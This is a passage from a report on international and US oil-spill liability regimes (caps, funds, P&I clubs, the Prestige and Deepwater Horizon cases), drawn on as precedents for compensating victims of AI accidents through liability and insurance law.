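|---|---|---|
| Owner's insurer | 32.9m | 32.9m |
| 1992 Fund | 170.1m | 170.1m |
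| Supplementary Fund | – | 203.0m |
| Victims, or their government | 203.0m | 0 |

In the first country every victim gets half of their loss, because the Fund must treat claimants equally. In the second they all get paid in full.

Insurers and shipowners have since agreed to pay somewhat more than the treaties require. Under TOPIA, a voluntary agreement, shipowners reimburse half of what the Supplementary Fund pays, which would raise their side's share in the second country from 8% to 33%. Another agreement, STOPIA, raises the effective limit for small tankers to 20m SDR. Marchand presents both as part of the review of the regime after two large spills around 2000. The agreements change how shipping and oil companies divide the bill, but not what victims receive.

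The low cap also weakens the owner's incentive to prevent spills. If a safety measure cut the yearly chance of this spill from 1% to 0.5%, it would reduce expected damage by about 2m SDR a year but the owner's expected liability by only 0.16m. This leaves the owner in much the same position as a judgment-proof firm, though owners have other reasons to avoid a wreck, such as the value of the ship and the safety of the crew.

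Each oil company's levy to the fund depends on how much oil it receives, so a company that hires well-maintained tankers pays the same rate as one that hires the cheapest it can find. The levies raise money effectively but give individual companies almost no financial reason to prevent a spill.

Even the highest ceiling, about $1bn, is small next to the AI accidents in the earlier examples. It would cover about 1% of the losses from a $100bn catastrophe.

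### What victims have received

The funds have handled more than 150 spills since 1978 and paid £823m in compensation, according to their 2025 report. The Supplementary Fund has never had to pay. Most spills never reach the funds. Marchand reports that shipowners alone have historically met about 95% of claims. That figure comes from the shipping industry's own submission to the funds. Marchand also reports that in most cases the parties settled every claim out of court.

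The regime can handle large numbers of small claims. After the tanker *Princess Empress* sank in the Philippines in February 2023, a joint office of the Fund and the owner's insurer registered 40,842 claims, mostly from people in the fishing industry. By the end of 2025, 36,873 of them had received a payment. That many claimants probably would not have received payments in under three years if each had needed to sue the shipowner for negligence.

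The Fund also compensates victims when the liable shipowner can't be identified. In 2024 the barge *Gulfstream* sank off Tobago with no insurer, no known flag and no owner that investigators could identify with certainty. By the end of 2025 the Fund had paid about 44m Trinidad and Tobago dollars (roughly $6.5m). Those victims would have received nothing under a rule that made one party liable without a fund to back it.

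Other cases have gone slowly. Fifteen spill cases were still open at the end of 2025, the oldest from 2002. The *Bow Jubail*, a chemical and oil tanker, hit a jetty in Rotterdam in June 2018. More than seven years later, the Fund's experts had assessed only 20 of the 44 claims in the court proceedings there. Some of the delay came from a legal dispute over whether the tanker convention applied to an unladen ship that had spilled its own fuel.

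The Fund also defers payment to public authorities if their country is two or more years behind on its oil reports or its oil importers have not paid their contributions for that long. This rule applied to 16 countries at the end of 2025 and does not affect private victims.

The *Hebei Spirit* spill best illustrates how a ceiling on compensation affects victims. Claimants asked for 4,227bn won, and a Korean court awarded 432.9bn, about a tenth as much. The P&I club and the 1992 Fund paid up to the ceiling of 321.6bn won, enough to cover 74% of each award if shared proportionally. Victims received more than that because the Korean government put its own claims last and paid all the others in full, according to the International Group of P&I Clubs, IOPC Funds and ITOPF. Korean taxpayers therefore covered the part above the ceiling. South Korea now belongs to the Supplementary Fund.

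The gap between claims and awards is hard to interpret. Victims still have to prove what they lost, so the gap may mean that many people exaggerated their losses, or that people in small-scale fishing couldn't document theirs. After the *Solar 1* sank in the Philippines in 2006, the insurer and the Fund paid 26,870 claims and found another 132,642 inadmissible.

### Suing someone else

The conventions channel liability to the shipowner, but after each of three large spills off the coasts of France and Spain, claimants found a way to pursue someone with more money.

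The *Amoco Cadiz* lost its steering off Brittany in March 1978 and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. France had joined the 1969 Civil Liability Convention, which capped the owner's liability at less than $20m. The international fund would not open for another seven months. The registered owner was a subsidiary of Standard Oil of Indiana, later Amoco. To avoid the cap, the French government, local towns and businesses sued the parent company in Chicago, because the United States had never joined the convention.

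In 1984 the American judge found that the parent and a subsidiary that managed the ship had been negligent in maintaining the steering gear and training the crew. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 1992, and the final award, including interest, was around $200m. The victims received many times the cap, but waited fourteen years. The judgment also held liable the companies that made the maintenance decisions, which the convention would not have done.

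Marchand writes that this spill and another off Brittany in 1980 showed that the limits were too low. The two spills led to the higher limits that eventually took effect under the 1992 treaties. The new text also added managers and operators to the list of immune parties, so the company that managed the *Amoco Cadiz* would now be protected in a member country. The parent would be protected only if it fitted one of the roles on the list. The United States is still outside the treaty, so the list does not bind its courts. An AI channeling law would have the same weakness if it covered only some of the places where victims can sue a developer.

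The *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999 while carrying heavy fuel oil for the French oil company Total, which had inspected the ship before hiring it. The convention protects charterers from liability, but in September 2012 France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, the Cour de cassation, held that Total and other defendants had lost their immunity because they had acted recklessly and with knowledge that damage would probably result. The court also upheld their criminal convictions for pollution.

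The court also awarded compensation for damage to the environment itself. Marchand, who worked for ITOPF, the shipping industry's spill adviser, criticizes this as inconsistent with the treaty, and the director of the IOPC Funds objected that the courts had used a theoretical model to price the damage. Both are fair criticisms of how the French courts read the treaty. But if the harm was real, nobody pays for it under the treaty's narrower rule.

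The French town of Mesquer separately sued Total under European waste law for the cost of clearing up the oil. The European Court of Justice held that spilled oil mixed with water and sediment could count as waste, so a seller or charterer could count as the producer of that waste and owe the cost of disposal. The list of immune parties did not block this claim because the claim rested on a different law.

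The *Erika* rulings made it riskier for an oil company to hire an unsafe ship, a deterrent that the cap and the fund levies do not provide. They also made charterers' immunity less certain. A court may now later call a poor inspection reckless, so a charterer may want its own insurance.

### The *Prestige*

The longest of these disputes began in November 2002, when the *Prestige* sank off north-west Spain and spilled more than 63,000 tonnes of fuel oil. The owner's insurer, the London P&I club, deposited about €22.8m, the owner's liability cap, with a Spanish court. The Supplementary Fund did not yet exist, and the owner and the 1992 Fund together could pay at most 135m SDR, about €171.5m, under the limits then in force.

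Spain's losses were far larger. Its Supreme Court overturned the captain's acquittal and convicted him of reckless damage to the environment. It held the owner liable without a cap and the club liable up to the $1bn limit of its policy. Insurance Journal's *Spain Supreme Court Orders $1.7B Compensation for 2002 Prestige Oil Spill* (2018) reported that in December 2018 the court set the compensation at more than €1.5bn, payable to Spain, France, the region of Galicia and 269 other claimants. The treaty ceiling would have covered about 11% of that.

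The order against the club is hard to reconcile with the convention, which lets an insurer rely on the cap even when the owner has lost the right to it. Spain could get more than the cap only by relying on the club's insurance policy. The UK Supreme Court's *The Kingdom of Spain and another (Respondents) v The London Steam-Ship Owners'* summarizes two of that policy's terms. One required arbitration in London. The other was a "pay to be paid" clause, under which the club owed outsiders nothing until the shipowner had paid them in full. If the owner had no money, the club would never have to pay. The convention bars an insurer from using such a clause against claims within the cap, but it does not extend that bar to cover above the cap.

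The club started an arbitration in London, and in 2013 the arbitrator agreed that Spain and France had to arbitrate and that the club owed them nothing yet. The High Court allowed the club to enforce that decision. After Spain won in its own courts, the club began two more arbitrations. In 2023, the arbitrators decided that both governments owed the club compensation for suing in Spain. The Court of Appeal set those awards aside in December 2024, and the club appealed.

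By the time the UK Supreme Court heard the appeal in June 2026, the club was seeking €855m from Spain, the same amount Spain had been demanding from the club, according to *Vuelve el bumerán del Prestige* (González, 2026). The club wanted protection in case the two governments sued it again in another country.

On October 28, 2026, almost 24 years after the spill, the court sided with the club against Spain, which had suffered most of the damage. Atlántico's *El Supremo británico reconoce el derecho de la aseguradora del Prestige* (2026) reports that Spain cannot collect the €855m and that the club is entitled to compensation because Spain failed to arbitrate, although the ruling sets no amount. Law360's *Top UK Court Revives Insurer's Damages Bid In Oil Spill Dispute* adds that the ruling also applies to France.

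British insurers and shipowners welcomed the decision. Victims can still claim directly from an insurer up to the cap, since that right comes from the convention and not from the policy. But they can't count on the much larger cover that many shipowners carry above the cap. The headline of González (2026), *La última sentencia del Prestige blinda a la industria*, therefore seems too broad in describing the decision as shielding the industry from lawsuits over future spills.

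An AI law would face a similar difficulty. If the law requires $1bn of cover and a developer buys $5bn, a right of direct action limited to the required amount would leave victims subject to the policy's terms for the other $4bn. Those terms could require foreign arbitration, or require the developer to pay victims before the insurer pays anything. Lawmakers could extend direct action to the whole policy, but insurers would probably then charge more or sell less cover.

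### Ships that someone steers from shore

The list of immune parties also causes trouble because it describes jobs as they existed in 1992. Courts have already disagreed about who "performs services for the ship". In the *Erika* case, a Paris trial court limited the phrase to people who take part in running the vessel, which left out classification societies, the private bodies that inspect ships and certify their condition. The Cour de cassation thought that a classification society could in principle have immunity, but that this one had lost it by acting recklessly. When Spain sued the *Prestige*'s classification society in New York, a judge also read the phrase broadly.

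Remote operators, who navigate a ship or run some of its systems from a control center on land, raise a newer version of the same problem. The treaty does not name them, and whether it protects them may depend on who employs them. If the shipowner runs the center, its staff are probably the owner's "servants" (employees) and so immune, but they may not be if an independent company runs it. The treaty's term "crew" might cover them, and a draft IMO safety code for autonomous ships supports that reading by using the term "remote crew", but in 1992 everyone understood a crew to be on board. The treaty's term "operator" fits them less well than it seems to, because the French text uses a term for a business that runs a ship on its own account.

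Victims would lose little whether or not the remote operator is immune from suit. The shipowner remains strictly liable for the operator's carelessness, and the funds still pay compensation above the owner's limit. Without immunity, victims whose losses exceed the compensation ceiling can sue the remote operator for the rest. But one operator may supervise several ships at once, and the control center may have few assets, so such a claim could bankrupt the center and still pay victims very little.

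The argument for giving remote operators immunity is that they do much the same work as officers on the bridge, who are immune, and are no better able to pay for a large spill. An objection is that a company running many ships from one control center is well placed to prevent accidents, and immunity would weaken its reason to do so. The shipowner could still sue the company afterwards, and governments could prosecute serious carelessness, but neither is certain, especially when the control center is outside the country where the ship is registered.

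The IMO's Legal Committee has considered leaving the convention unchanged, agreeing on an interpretation of it, or amending it. An amendment would be the clearest option but slow. An interpretation would be quicker, but national courts would only have to take it into account, so they could still reach different conclusions about the same control room.

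## Shipowners' mutual insurers and ship safety

P&I clubs insure most of the tankers that the oil conventions cover. The twelve clubs in the International Group insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Marsh's *An eye on P&I*. Members own their club and pay for each other's accidents, so each has some interest in how carefully the others run their ships. This interest could make a club a better safety regulator than a commercial insurer, but only if its members or managers act on it.

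### Why shipowners insured each other

Around 1800, roughly twenty mutual "hull clubs" insured British ships against loss or damage. Most served local owners in trades such as coal, timber and fishing. *Organizational Choice in UK Marine Insurance* (Pearson and Doe, 2015) describes how the clubs chose and monitored their members. Owners had to be elected to join. A club in South Shields turned away badly built ships, inspected the rest every year and set deadlines for repairs, and it could expel owners who missed them. It also capped its cover, so owners bore about a third of the loss of a ship.

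In 1809 the secretary of a London club put the cost to members at about 5 guineas per £100 of cover, when the usual rate at Lloyd's for similar ships was about 9. The secretary had an interest in making the club look good, and the clubs also saved money by employing no agents and paying no commission. The gap therefore doesn't measure how many wrecks the inspections prevented.

Liability clubs formed after laws of 1846 and 1847 allowed the families of people killed through negligence to sue, and allowed harbor authorities to recover the cost of repairing docks and removing wrecks. Lloyd's policies excluded many liabilities to third parties. The hull clubs had meanwhile lost many of the newer ships to Lloyd's and to new insurance companies, so several set up separate mutuals for liabilities. The first, in 1855, was the Shipowners' Mutual Protection Society, now called Britannia. In 1899 six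 clubs agreed to share their largest claims.

Müntzing's (2009) master's thesis, *Mutuality in P&I Insurance*, suggests that commercial insurers avoided this business at first because they had no past claims to price it from. Insurers of AI have the same difficulty today. But the clubs now have ample records and still dominate the market, so missing data can't fully explain their dominance. Müntzing puts more weight on legal uncertainty. A new law or court ruling can raise every owner's liabilities at once, and a mutual can respond by asking its members for more money afterwards.

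### How a club works

An owner enters ships in a club for a year and pays an "advance call", which is the owner's share of what the managers estimate the club will need that year. The share is usually set as a rate per ton for each ship. If claims turn out higher than expected, the club can make a supplementary call. The club has no outside shareholders, so any surplus stays in its reserves or goes back to members.

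A board of mostly shipowners sets policy. Professional managers run the club from day to day and, according to UK P&I Club, report to the board. The managers decide which ships to accept and at what price. They can refuse a ship, accept it on condition that the owner repairs it, or withdraw cover from an owner who breaks the club's rules. Refusing a tanker at the start is simpler than withdrawing cover later, because the tanker convention normally requires three months' notice before cancellation.

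The early clubs stayed small, partly because their close checks on ships and members were hard to do on a large scale. Even in the early twentieth century, committee members of the Steamship Mutual, a club founded in 1909, personally examined ships involved in claims. After the Second World War, its managers travelled abroad to recruit members, and by 1960 seven of its eleven board members were based outside Britain. Pearson and Doe mention that the managers were paid according to performance, which gave them a reason to want growth.

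That growth weakened the original check on carelessness, because an owner in Bremen knows little about how an owner in Mumbai maintains a ship. Bennett (2000) studies the clubs as regulators in *Mutuality at a Distance* and argues that they now use central managers to calculate and price risks while also working to maintain trust among members.

### A $2.8bn claim

On March 26, 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power as it left Baltimore and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers. The ship's insurer was Britannia, the club founded in 1855.

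The owner and operator of the *Dali* announced a settlement in principle with Maryland in April 2026 (Maryland Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement in Principle with Owners and Operators*, 2026). Lockton's *Baltimore bridge collapse* puts the settlement at $2.25bn, on top of $102m they had already agreed to pay the federal government. The clubs have reserved more than $2.8bn for the whole accident, the largest claim in their history (Rosanes, *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory*).

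No single club could easily pay that much. The first column of figures below divides a $2.8bn claim using the layers that the International Group of P&I Clubs had in place for 2024/25. The second uses the layers for 2026/27, from *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025) by Gard, one of the twelve clubs.

| Who pays | 2024/25 layers | 2026/27 layers |
|---|---|---|
| The ship's own club | $10m | $10m |
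| All the clubs, through their pool | $90m | $90m |
| Reinsurance that the clubs buy together | $2,000m | $2,250m |
| Collective overspill reinsurance | $700m | $450m |
| Extra call on the members of every club | $0 | $0 |

The clubs keep a little more of the risk than the table shows, because their jointly owned reinsurance company, Hydra, pays up to roughly $100m a year of claims in the lowest reinsurance layer.

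The overspill reinsurance can pay up to $1bn, so about $300m of it remains for the *Dali*. Above that, the clubs could make an **overspill call**, a retrospective premium on shipowners who had nothing to do with the accident. They have never made one. A member would owe at most 2.5% of the property damage limit that a 1976 treaty sets for each of its ships. For a ship of 50,000 gross tons, that comes to about $250,000. In 2025 Marsh put the theoretical limit for overspill claims at $8.9bn.

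Victims couldn't count on all of that sum, because the clubs would first have to collect it from thousands of owners. Lockton explains that if the club bringing the claim collects only 80% of its own members' share, the other clubs' contributions also fall to 80%. An industry-wide levy is therefore less secure than money already set aside. Reinsurers may also fail to pay. One at first refused to pay $180m of the *Dali* claim, and the clubs covered the gap until it agreed to pay. They could do this because they hold $6.8bn in combined reserves.

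The Group's limit for oil pollution, including tanker spills, is much lower at $1bn per claim, which was also the policy limit at issue in the *Prestige* dispute.

Even $3bn of insurance doesn't help people whose losses the law won't compensate. Many businesses lost income when the port of Baltimore closed, but a federal judge has thrown out most of the remaining claims for such losses (Simpson, 2026, *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*). The ship's owner has also asked the court to limit its total liability to about $44m under an 1851 law, and a trial on that request began in June 2026.

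### How clubs try to prevent accidents

Sharing losses creates moral hazard. If 1,000 similar ships split a $5m claim equally, the owner who caused it pays only $5,000. Clubs counter this by raising premiums after claims. Müntzing reports that they regularly use the claims records of both the ship and its owner to set premiums. But an owner may still skimp on maintenance and hope to avoid an accident, and Müntzing doubts that higher premiums alone will deter this.

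The clubs apply a similar rule to each other. Each club's share of the pool depends on its tonnage, premium income and loss record, according to Marsh's *An Eye on P&I 5*. West P&I's *Report and Accounts 2026* (2026) attributes the club's low pool share of 7.63% to its good recent record. At that share, the club would pay about $6.9m of the pooled part of another club's $100m claim, compared with $9m at a 10% share. A club that accepts many badly run ships can therefore expect to pay more towards other clubs' claims too.

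For the layers above the pool, by contrast, Gard lists one reinsurance rate for each type of ship. The rate for tankers carrying crude and other heavy oils is $0.5758 per gross ton, so the owner of a tanker of 50,000 gross tons pays about $29,000 a year, however careful the owner is. If poor maintenance adds a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $500m accident, it raises the expected cost of the layers above $100m by $400,000 a year but doesn't change the ship's reinsurance rate. The club can still charge the owner more for its own layer if it notices the poor maintenance.

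The Group does adjust the rates for whole categories of ship. For 2026/27 the rate for container ships rose by 15%, while the rates for most other categories fell. Gard attributes such changes to each category's claims record, which for container ships now includes the *Dali*. Like the oil funds' levies, the increase gives an individual owner very little reason to prevent an accident.

Clubs can also inspect ships, often because a ship is old or the club has not insured it before. In a **condition survey**, a surveyor goes aboard and lists defects that the owner must fix to obtain or keep full cover. Club rules also require a ship to stay "in class", meaning a classification society must continue to certify its condition. Clubs therefore do not have to inspect every ship themselves, but they depend on the society's work.

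Most of the clubs' other safety work is advice. Müntzing describes bulletins, videos, online databases and training courses, many produced by former ships' officers on the clubs' staff. The clubs impose few binding rules of conduct. Müntzing suggests this is probably because the shipowner is both the club's customer and, in effect, the managers' employer. But owners may take advice more seriously from managers who work for them than from a company trying to protect its shareholders' profits.

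### Does it make ships safer?

There is plenty of evidence that clubs do safety work. London P&I Club lists loss prevention and ship inspection among its activities, and the International Group of P&I Clubs' *IG Sustainability Report 2024* (2024) describes clubs sharing expertise to prevent disasters. Neither claim shows how many accidents this work prevented. Even the spending is hard to trace, because the clubs' accounts did not list loss prevention separately when Müntzing examined them in 2009.

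The best comparison between clubs uses government inspections in port. Inspectors found an average of 1.42 defects per visit on bulk carriers that the UK P&I Club insured, against 2.16 for the Group as a whole (figures from the trade association Intercargo, given in the UK P&I Club's *UK Club comes top of Intercargo study on Port State Control benchmarking*). Maritime Risk International's *UK Club best on PSC compliance* reports that the club believed its loss-prevention work was working.

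The UK Club may have been responsible for its ships' better record, but the figures are weak evidence of this. The club's ships were already better, and they improved at nearly the same rate as the rest. The club's average fell by 22% between 2011 and 2012, while the Group's fell by 19%. A club can also get a good average by accepting good ships. Selecting ships carefully is useful if it leaves bad operators without cover, but not if they join another club. A better test would follow the same ships as they moved between clubs.

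Industry-wide trends are no better evidence. Reported shipping incidents fell from 3,353 in 2024 to 2,818 in 2025, according to Allianz Commercial's *Safety and Shipping Review 2026* (2026), but the fall could have many causes besides the clubs.

Bennett (2001), in *Mutual risk*, examined how the clubs turn a shared interest in safety into individual behavior and concluded that they make a "modest contribution" to safety and environmental regulation. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, proposes AI insurance pools modeled on the clubs and credits the clubs with substantial safety improvements, but offers no supporting accident data.

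Clubs may also tolerate risks that they could refuse. In the early 2000s the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, urged insurers to identify substandard ships and deny them cover until the owners fixed them, as *Marine insurers should refuse to pay says OECD* reports. Eight governments later submitted a paper on information sharing between marine insurers to a working group of the international oil fund, according to the IOPC Funds document list. Without such sharing, an owner refused by one insurer can apply to another without revealing the reason. Carden, a senior manager at the firm that runs the UK P&I Club, openly asked whether the clubs' safety net "helps to support and subsidise" low standards.

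Competition makes it harder for clubs to refuse cover. An agreement among the Group's clubs limits how far they can undercut each other to win members, but owners can still bargain. Insurance Business' *P&I market faces renewed claims pressure* reports that clubs have often accepted smaller premium increases than they wanted in return for higher deductibles or changes in cover. Higher deductibles may improve safety because they leave more of each loss with the owner, whereas a discount for a risky owner would reduce it.

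Clubs have also competed on safety advice. Paul Jennings, then chairman of the International Group, told Lloyd's List that clubs were giving up "small competitive advantages" from some loss-prevention work to share what they knew. Sharing should help safety, but his remark suggests that clubs had previously kept some of this knowledge to themselves.

The *Erika* and the *Prestige* are more troubling. Both were old tankers with a Group club as insurer and valid certificates from a classification society, yet neither check kept them in port. We can't tell from two disasters how many others the same checks prevented, but these two show how a club, a society and a port inspector can each assume that someone else has looked closely enough.

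In an example outside the clubs' main business, Bunwaree argues in *Curbing dark activity at sea* that marine insurers in England enable fishing vessels to illegally switch off their tracking systems, because the vessels could not operate without insurance. The insurers could refuse cover in these cases but choose not to.

### Insurance as permission to trade

The European Union used that power against Iran in 2012. From July 1 it banned European companies from insuring or reinsuring ships that carried Iranian oil. Most of the Group's clubs operated from Europe, and those elsewhere relied on reinsurance bought largely in London, so few owners could replace their usual cover.

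South Korea gives the clearest evidence of the effect. The United States had exempted the country from sanctions for buying Iranian oil, but South Korean refiners still suspended imports that summer because they couldn't insure the tankers. They resumed a few months later, after Iran offered to deliver the oil on its own ships with its own insurance. Japan kept some imports going by passing a law under which the government guaranteed up to $7.6bn of liability per tanker. India allowed its state insurers to provide much less cover.

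Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.5 million in 2012, partly because of the insurance ban. Europe also stopped buying Iranian oil on the day the ban took full effect, and American sanctions made it hard for other countries to pay for it.

The ban worked as well as it did because a tanker without an accepted insurance certificate can't enter most ports. An AI insurance mandate would need a similar point of control, such as access to large data centers. Otherwise developers could operate without insurance.

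The episode also concerned foreign policy, not safety. The ships that lost their cover were no more likely to spill oil than before, and some of the replacement cover gave victims less protection.

### Ships outside the Group

The same problem has since become much larger. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Western governments allowed their insurers to cover shipments of Russian crude only if the oil sold at or below a capped price, initially $60 a barrel. Hundreds of tankers, known as the **shadow fleet**, now carry Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan oil outside these restrictions. Many are old, have owners who are hard to identify, and are insured outside the Group.

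Withdrawing cover from such a ship improves safety only if the ship stops sailing. If it finds an insurer outside the Group, it escapes the clubs' surveys and claims-based premiums, and the new insurer may be unable or unwilling to pay victims of a spill. Some insurers outside the Group are sound, but a port official shown a certificate from an unfamiliar company may find it hard to tell whether that company is sound.

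Some insurance certificates are worthless. Norwegian authorities found that Ro Marine had issued insurance papers without a licence, including for tankers carrying Russian oil. Other ships have real insurance, but too little. The Russian tanker *Volgoneft 139*, which broke apart in the Kerch Strait in 2007, was insured for 3m SDR, when the convention required at least 4.51m.

In 2021 the international oil fund told the IMO's Legal Committee about 147 incidents that involved problems with insurers outside the Group. In 44 of them the ship had no insurer or nobody could identify one, according to IUMI (2025), the marine insurers' trade association. We can't calculate from these figures how often these insurers fail to pay, because we would also need to know how many claims they settled without trouble.

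The IMO has tried to make the certificates more reliable. Its 2014 guidelines advise governments on which insurers to accept, and a 2024 revision added criteria for judging the certificates. But each government still decides for itself. IUMI reports that Turkey raised the problem of uninsured and unsafe ships again at the oil fund's meeting in November 2025, but that the other members decided to take no further action because the IMO was already dealing with it.

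Ships that pass a coast without stopping are especially hard to check. In December 2024 twelve European countries agreed to ask suspected shadow-fleet tankers for proof of insurance as they passed through waters such as the English Channel and the Danish straits. A tanker bound for a port elsewhere can decline to answer, and the law of the sea gives the coastal country limited power to stop it.

The *Nesa R3*, which was insured outside the Group, sank off Oman in 2013 with a cargo of bitumen. Neither its owner nor its insurer paid the victims, so the 1992 Fund compensated them and then had to sue both companies. In May 2023 the *Pablo*, an empty tanker that had carried Iranian oil, exploded off Malaysia. Three of its crew went missing, and no insurer came forward to deal with the wreck.

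Even in a member country, the Fund pays nothing for deaths among a ship's crew.

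## The US Oil Pollution Act and the fall in spills

The United States helped negotiate the tanker conventions but did not join them. Like them, its own law, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, combines strict liability, a liability cap, compulsory cover and a fund. But the Act makes several parties liable instead of one, removes the cap more readily, and also lets victims sue under state law.

### Why Congress wrote its own law

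The main obstacle to joining the conventions was that they would have overridden state laws that made polluters pay more, which the Senate would not accept. Wang (2011) points out in *Civil Liability for Marine Oil Pollution Damage* that low caps mattered less at first, because the 1969 convention's limits were higher than those in the law Congress passed the next year. Other governments revised the treaties in 1984, partly to persuade the United States to join. Senators still thought the limits were too low, and they objected that channeling would stop victims from suing other parties. Supporters in the House replied that even under unlimited liability, victims can recover little from a tanker owner with few assets.

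On March 24, 1989, the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground on Bligh Reef in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of crude oil. ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* (2026) ranks it 36th among tanker spills since 1967, but it was the largest in US waters. Exxon spent more than $2bn on the clean-up and $900m to settle civil claims by the federal and Alaskan governments. House supporters of the treaties had said the treaties could pay at most $400m for one spill, and only if the United States joined. Exxon could afford to pay far more. Litigation over punitive damages lasted until 2008, when the Supreme Court cut them to $507.5m.

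Senator George Mitchell called the spill "conclusive evidence against pre-empting state law", and the House agreed not to pre-empt it. In return, the final bill kept the House's higher caps. Congress dropped a House proposal to make the cargo owner liable if the shipowner did not pay.

### What the Act requires

The Act makes the "responsible party" strictly liable for clean-up costs and damages. For a ship, the responsible parties are the owner, the operator and any demise charterer (a company that hires the ship without a crew and runs it as its own), and they are jointly and severally liable. The Act gives no immunity to anyone else, so it doesn't legally channel liability. By 1992, 19 states had imposed unlimited strict liability for spills, and many of them extended it to cargo owners and charterers, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Tanker Owners Copy with OPA, But* (1992).

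The Act originally capped liability for a tanker spill at $1,200 per gross ton or $10m, whichever was greater. That came to $60m for a ship of 50,000 gross tons, against about $22m under the 1984 treaty text that Congress rejected. The cap is also much easier to lose than the conventions' cap. It does not apply if the spill results from gross negligence or from a breach of a federal safety rule, including a breach by an employee or contractor, so owners have a financial reason to make sure the crew follows the rules. In 2006 Congress set a higher cap for large single-hulled tankers ($3,000 per gross ton) than for double-hulled ones ($1,900), which tied the cap to a precaution that anyone can check.

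Victims can claim from the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund for losses above the cap, or when the responsible party does not pay. The Fund gets most of its money from a tax on each barrel of oil. A careful oil company pays the same rate as a careless one, as with the international funds' levies. *Maritime Transportation*, a 2007 report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, estimated the total cost of major spills since 1990 at $860m to $1.1bn. The Fund had been able to cover what responsible parties did not pay, but the auditors warned that the liability limits needed attention, partly because nobody had adjusted them for inflation.

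### The certificates that the clubs refused to issue

Most ships over 300 gross tons need a certificate of financial responsibility to use US ports. To get one, the operator must show the Coast Guard that someone will pay claims up to the cap. This guarantor can be an insurer, a surety company (which sells guarantees), a parent company or the operator itself. Victims can sue the guarantor directly. It can't refuse to pay on the grounds that the owner missed a premium or lied on the application, but it never owes more than the guaranteed amount. One guarantee covers the owner, the operator and the demise charterer together.

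The Coast Guard had doubts about letting companies rely on their own assets, noting in *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels)* (1996) that a company can run its assets down without the agency knowing. But the option was useful in one way, because some parent companies qualified for it by registering as the operators of their subsidiaries' ships, which made the parents liable for spills that a one-ship company could not have paid for.

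The P&I clubs refused to be guarantors. They already accepted direct claims under the conventions, but they feared American courts and called the risks under the Act uninsurable, as The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, reported. West of England's *OPA 90* (1994) describes one club's board worrying that a US court might treat the club as a guarantor if it confirmed in writing that it insured a ship. In 1992 the Petroleum Industry Research Foundation thought probably no ship would qualify under the proposed rules, according to Oil & Gas Journal's summary of its study. The foundation still expected someone to find a solution, because it considered a halt to American seaborne trade unthinkable.

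New companies replaced the clubs only just in time. Six days before the December 28, 1994 deadline, only two independent firms were ready to supply certificates, according to The Royal Gazette's *Full steam ahead for Bermuda pair Shoreline and First Line*. Shoreline was a mutual whose members had to make up any shortfall. First Line charged a fixed price, which Maritime Reporter (1994) gave as 50 cents per gross ton a year for tankers carrying heavy oils, plus 25 to 40 cents per ton for each voyage. A tanker of 50,000 gross tons making four voyages a year would have paid between $75,000 and $105,000. A third scheme, OPAClub, required tanker owners to provide bank letters of credit worth at least $3.5m. *Letters of credit sunk OPAClub* (Garfield, 1994) reported that the scheme collapsed that month because owners could not or would not tie up the money.

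By the end of 1996 Shoreline alone had issued 1,928 guarantees (The Royal Gazette). By then the managers of three clubs had helped set up another guarantor, SIGCo, which replaced First Line and became the market leader. The clubs themselves still refused to sign guarantees. Surety companies later offered certificates to dry cargo ships for $1,000 each, according to UK P&I Club's *Circular 4/98* (1998).

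Most tanker owners kept trading with the United States, though some stopped carrying crude to mainland ports and unloaded offshore or in the Caribbean instead. Seaborne oil imports rose by 19% between 1990 and 1994, and tanker port calls rose from 3,207 to 3,573 (National Academies' *Operational Makeup of the Maritime Oil Transportation Industry*). Those figures stop before the certificate deadline, so they show only that owners tolerated the new liability. Imports kept growing after the deadline, which is better evidence that owners also accepted the certificates. Ramseur (2008), in *Oil Spills in U.S. Coastal Waters*, describes a steady rise over two decades.

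This is a good reason to doubt insurers who say a mandate will leave an industry without cover, but it's a weaker precedent for AI than it looks. Although the clubs refused to guarantee payment to victims, they kept insuring their members for $500m or more per spill. First Line mostly bore the risk that a club would refuse to pay, for example because the owner had not paid its calls, and the owner had to reimburse First Line for anything it paid out. The new firms were therefore adding a fairly limited guarantee to insurance that already existed. A frontier developer that needed $20bn of cover would have no such insurance.

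The change also raised shipowners' costs. The foundation reported that the price of their insurance had at least tripled in two years, and that some had restructured their companies to put fewer assets at risk, which undermines uncapped liability.

### Deepwater Horizon

The Act also covers offshore wells, where the responsible party is normally the company that leases the site. On April 20, 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well destroyed the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*, killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in US history. BP held 65% of the lease, Anadarko 25% and a Mitsui subsidiary, MOEX, 10%. Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had cemented the well.

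The cap on damages was $75m, though it didn't apply to clean-up costs or penalties. BP gave up the cap within months, and would probably have lost it anyway, since a federal judge found in 2014 that BP had been grossly negligent. BP eventually put its total cost at about $65bn before tax. That total includes clean-up costs and penalties, but BP's settlement for damage to natural resources alone was $8.1bn, more than 100 times the cap.

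BP recovered little of this from the other companies:

| Company | Role | Paid to BP |
|---|---|---|
| Anadarko | 25% of the lease | $4bn |
| MOEX | 10% of the lease | $1.07bn |
| Cameron | Made the blowout preventer | $250m |
| Weatherford | Supplied well equipment | $75m |

These payments come to about $5.4bn, or 8% of the total. The judge assigned 30% of the fault to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, but BP had promised in its contracts to cover both firms' liability for pollution from the well. The court enforced those promises for compensation, though not for punitive damages or civil penalties. BP had in effect channeled most of the liability to itself by contract. Transocean still paid $1.4bn in civil and criminal penalties, and Halliburton agreed to pay about $1.1bn to settle private claims.

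BP could pay because it was very large. Compulsory cover contributed almost nothing, since the Act required at most $150m for an offshore facility. If a company with $5bn in assets had drilled the same well, victims would have had to rely on its partners, its contractors and the Trust Fund, which at the time could spend at most $1bn on one incident.

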